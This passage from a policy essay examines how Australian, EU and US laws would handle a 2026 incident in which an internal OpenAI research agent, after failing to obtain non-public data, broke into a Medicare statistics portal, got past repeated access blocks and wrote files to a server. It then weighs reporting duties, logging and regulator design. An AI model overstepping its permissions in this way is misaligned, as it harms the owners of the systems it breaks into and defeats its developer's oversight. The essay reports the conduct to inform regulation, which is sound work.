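The American laws address internal use directly. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models. The summaries are confidential, and the developer carries out the assessments itself. The EU's position is less clear. Under a recital to the AI Act, the duties should not apply to purely internal use if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue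 over whether its use meets these two conditions.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages tabled in Parliament.

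According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server, but no personal Medicare information is known to have been affected. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

The delay before the government knew had three parts:

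- OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- It took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- The government took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours.

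### Would any law have required a report?

No online safety power fits the breach. eSafety could have sent OpenAI a transparency notice because OpenAI offers ChatGPT to Australians, but the questions must concern the government's safety expectations for such services, and an agent doing research inside the company was not part of ChatGPT. The breach involved no post or image that a removal notice could identify, and the 2024 standard deals with material that a service's users can generate or find. In the EU, the Commission designated ChatGPT ten weeks after the breach, and only as a search engine.

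The frontier laws come closer, but they very probably would not have applied either. Under the RAISE Act, a "critical safety incident" must involve one of the following:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

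Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The agent got around the portal's defences, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. California's definition is nearly the same. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and there is no sign that the breach caused any of these. Even if the breach had met one of the definitions, OpenAI would have reported it to officials in California, New York or the EU, who would have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

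New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut the 29 days in this case to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe it has.

Criminal law did not clearly apply either, because unauthorised access offences generally require a person who knew or intended what was happening. When a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

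### What Australia plans to do

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would be legally required to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. Companies that did not comply would face "significant penalties". White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosures about each company's safety framework. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

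The same day, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. It did not publish the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which only tells the government to "consider" a mandatory scheme, so Albanese's announcement went further than the recommendation.

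The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. Under the proposed offence, a court would examine the company's precautions rather than what an AI agent intended. Those precautions might be hard to judge, because courts have little experience of what a reasonable AI developer does.

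A parliamentary committee had recommended stronger measures in October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not apply to a company that trains its models elsewhere. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

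### Define companies by what they do

The Grok case showed the problem with defining a company by its product's features. Australia's 2024 standard instead gave model hosts their own category. A law for frontier developers could similarly set separate duties for training a model, using it internally, offering it as a service and distributing its weights. OpenAI would then have duties for each of these activities, even when the system involved was outside ChatGPT, as the Medicare agent was.

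The American laws define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a sufficiently large model. Suppose a start-up downloads such a model, trains it a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and sells access to it. The start-up probably isn't a frontier developer under these laws, although it made the model more dangerous. A definition based on what each company does could cover the start-up.

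The objection is that more categories lead to more arguments about which one applies, as the industry complained in Australia. A compute threshold avoids much of this because a developer can work out before launch whether its model exceeds it. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may come to match one that was above that threshold when the law passed. A sensible compromise would assign duties based on what developers do, and set how heavy those duties are using a numerical threshold that a regulator can revise.

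### Make companies answer first

A regulator can require a company to answer questions before anyone has settled how safe a model must be, and a court can usually tell whether the company answered. eSafety received X Corp's missing answers long before the court settled the penalty. *AI regulation in Australia must compel information from artificial intelligence companies*, an April 2026 commentary in the Australian Financial Review, called for mandatory disclosure by frontier developers and vetting of their models before release.

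Getting answers from companies may change little on its own, as eSafety found with the largest platforms. A regulator also has to know what to ask, and even a question about the Medicare portal would not have helped in July 2026, because OpenAI does not appear to have known about the breach then.

A duty to report incidents deals with that problem, but it could discourage companies from looking for them. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing an enormous number of old runs. If companies must report every discovery, and a report could lead to prosecution, others may search less thoroughly. A reporting law should therefore require developers to keep logs of what their agents do on outside systems and to review them regularly. It could also reduce the penalty for a company that finds and reports its own failure promptly.

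### Give regulators access and people who can use it

Somebody also has to check the answers, so Inman Grant wants powers to examine AI systems independently. The Australian government plans to have its AI Safety Institute test frontier models, and the institute has already begun safety tests, according to the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

Staff may be harder to get than legal powers. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the November plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" A frontier developer can pay the few people who know how to test its models far more than a government department can. If the institute hires from the companies, it gets the expertise, but some of those hires will expect to return to the industry.

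Access also carries risks. Giving an inspector an unreleased model creates another way it could be stolen, and an expert who works inside a company for years may come to share its outlook. Short postings and tests on the company's own computers would reduce these risks. Testing before release would not have been enough in the Medicare case, because the agent was already working inside OpenAI. Inspectors would have needed to see how the company restricted and monitored its internal agents.

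### Do not treat every harm as content

Australia's 2024 standard covers the worst material in detail, but it does not address a break-in or a chatbot that habitually makes a lonely child feel guilty for logging off, because neither is a piece of content. The new Digital Duty of Care extends to harmful conduct, so it helps in the chatbot case. It still applies to online services, however, so it very probably would not cover an agent that OpenAI used only internally.

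Legislators have good reason to favour content categories, because a company can train moderators to recognise a prohibited image. A general duty to prevent "harm" leaves the company unsure what it must do and may lead it to block lawful speech. The frontier laws avoid this vagueness by describing catastrophes, but their thresholds are too high to cover the Medicare breach.

An incident law could instead define an incident by what the system did, regardless of the damage. Gaining access to a computer without permission is fairly easy to define, and a company would have to report it even if the agent had read only a list of file names. The Australian review's phrase "agentic cyber incidents" suggests this approach. Its other phrase, "misaligned behaviour", is much too broad on its own, since it could cover a model that answers in English when a user asked for French.

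Such a rule would produce many reports of harmless events, and a small regulator might miss the serious ones among them. But minor incidents are useful warnings. OpenAI's agent read a statistics portal in June, and the same behaviour on a hospital's systems could have been far worse.

### Expect distribution to be the weak point

Removing a model from one site did not stop people from sharing it on another. The frontier laws partly address this problem because they apply before a model is published. A developer that releases open weights and runs no service escapes most online safety duties, but it still counts as a frontier developer under California and New York law because it trained the model. The EU's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

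Once a model is released, the laws written for frontier developers have the same limits as the older ones. Publishing a safety report does not remove model files that people have already downloaded. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, so it can apply to a foreign open-weight model. But if the developer has no American assets, New York's fines may be as hard to collect as Ofcom's were from 4chan.

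Open weights let outside researchers study a model and let small companies avoid depending on a handful of suppliers. Some people would restrict open-weight releases altogether, which would lose these benefits. Requiring developers to test for the most serious dangers before publishing would interfere with far fewer releases.

The leading frontier developers do not release the weights of their strongest models, so theft is the more urgent distribution problem for them. The American laws require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but set no minimum security standard, so a developer could comply by publishing and following a weak plan.

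### A new regulator or an existing one?

Until late 2026, the Australian government mostly favoured using existing regulators for AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, argued that this approach was flexible and practical and used regulators' existing expertise. The Australian Government (2026) took the same position in March in its response to a Senate inquiry. In July it divided its AI priorities among several ministers, assigning the duty of care to the communications minister and privacy to the attorney-general.

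There are strong arguments for giving this work to an existing online safety regulator. A fake intimate image does the same harm whether someone made it with Grok or ordinary editing software, and eSafety already knows how to help the person in it. An existing regulator also has investigators, tested powers and court rulings to rely on, whereas a new body would have to fight its own first cases.

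Albanese's November announcement added a specialised regulator for frontier companies. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also included an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to watch the technology in its final report that month.

The best argument for a separate body is that the two jobs need different people. In evidence to a federal AI inquiry in October, Inman Grant called for better protection of young and vulnerable users from harmful AI content, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). That is the right priority for an online safety regulator, but it would leave little time for questions such as whether a model can escape a testing environment. eSafety is also about to take on the duty of care and get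 a new commissioner. McConvey (2026) reported in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* that the government has considered replacing the single commissioner with a committee.

New York took a middle course by putting its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reports that state officials presented this as building on the agency. The office can start with the department's lawyers and procedures, though it may have to compete with banks and insurers for the department's attention.

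Separate bodies seem the better choice for Australia, provided the law makes them share information. eSafety could supervise ChatGPT as a service while the new AI regulator dealt with how OpenAI trains models and uses them internally. Some matters would concern both. If a change in training led a model to encourage self-harm, for example, eSafety would see the complaints and the AI regulator would have access to the training records. The law should also tell developers exactly where to report an incident, because an earlier warning went to an inbox that staff check once a day.
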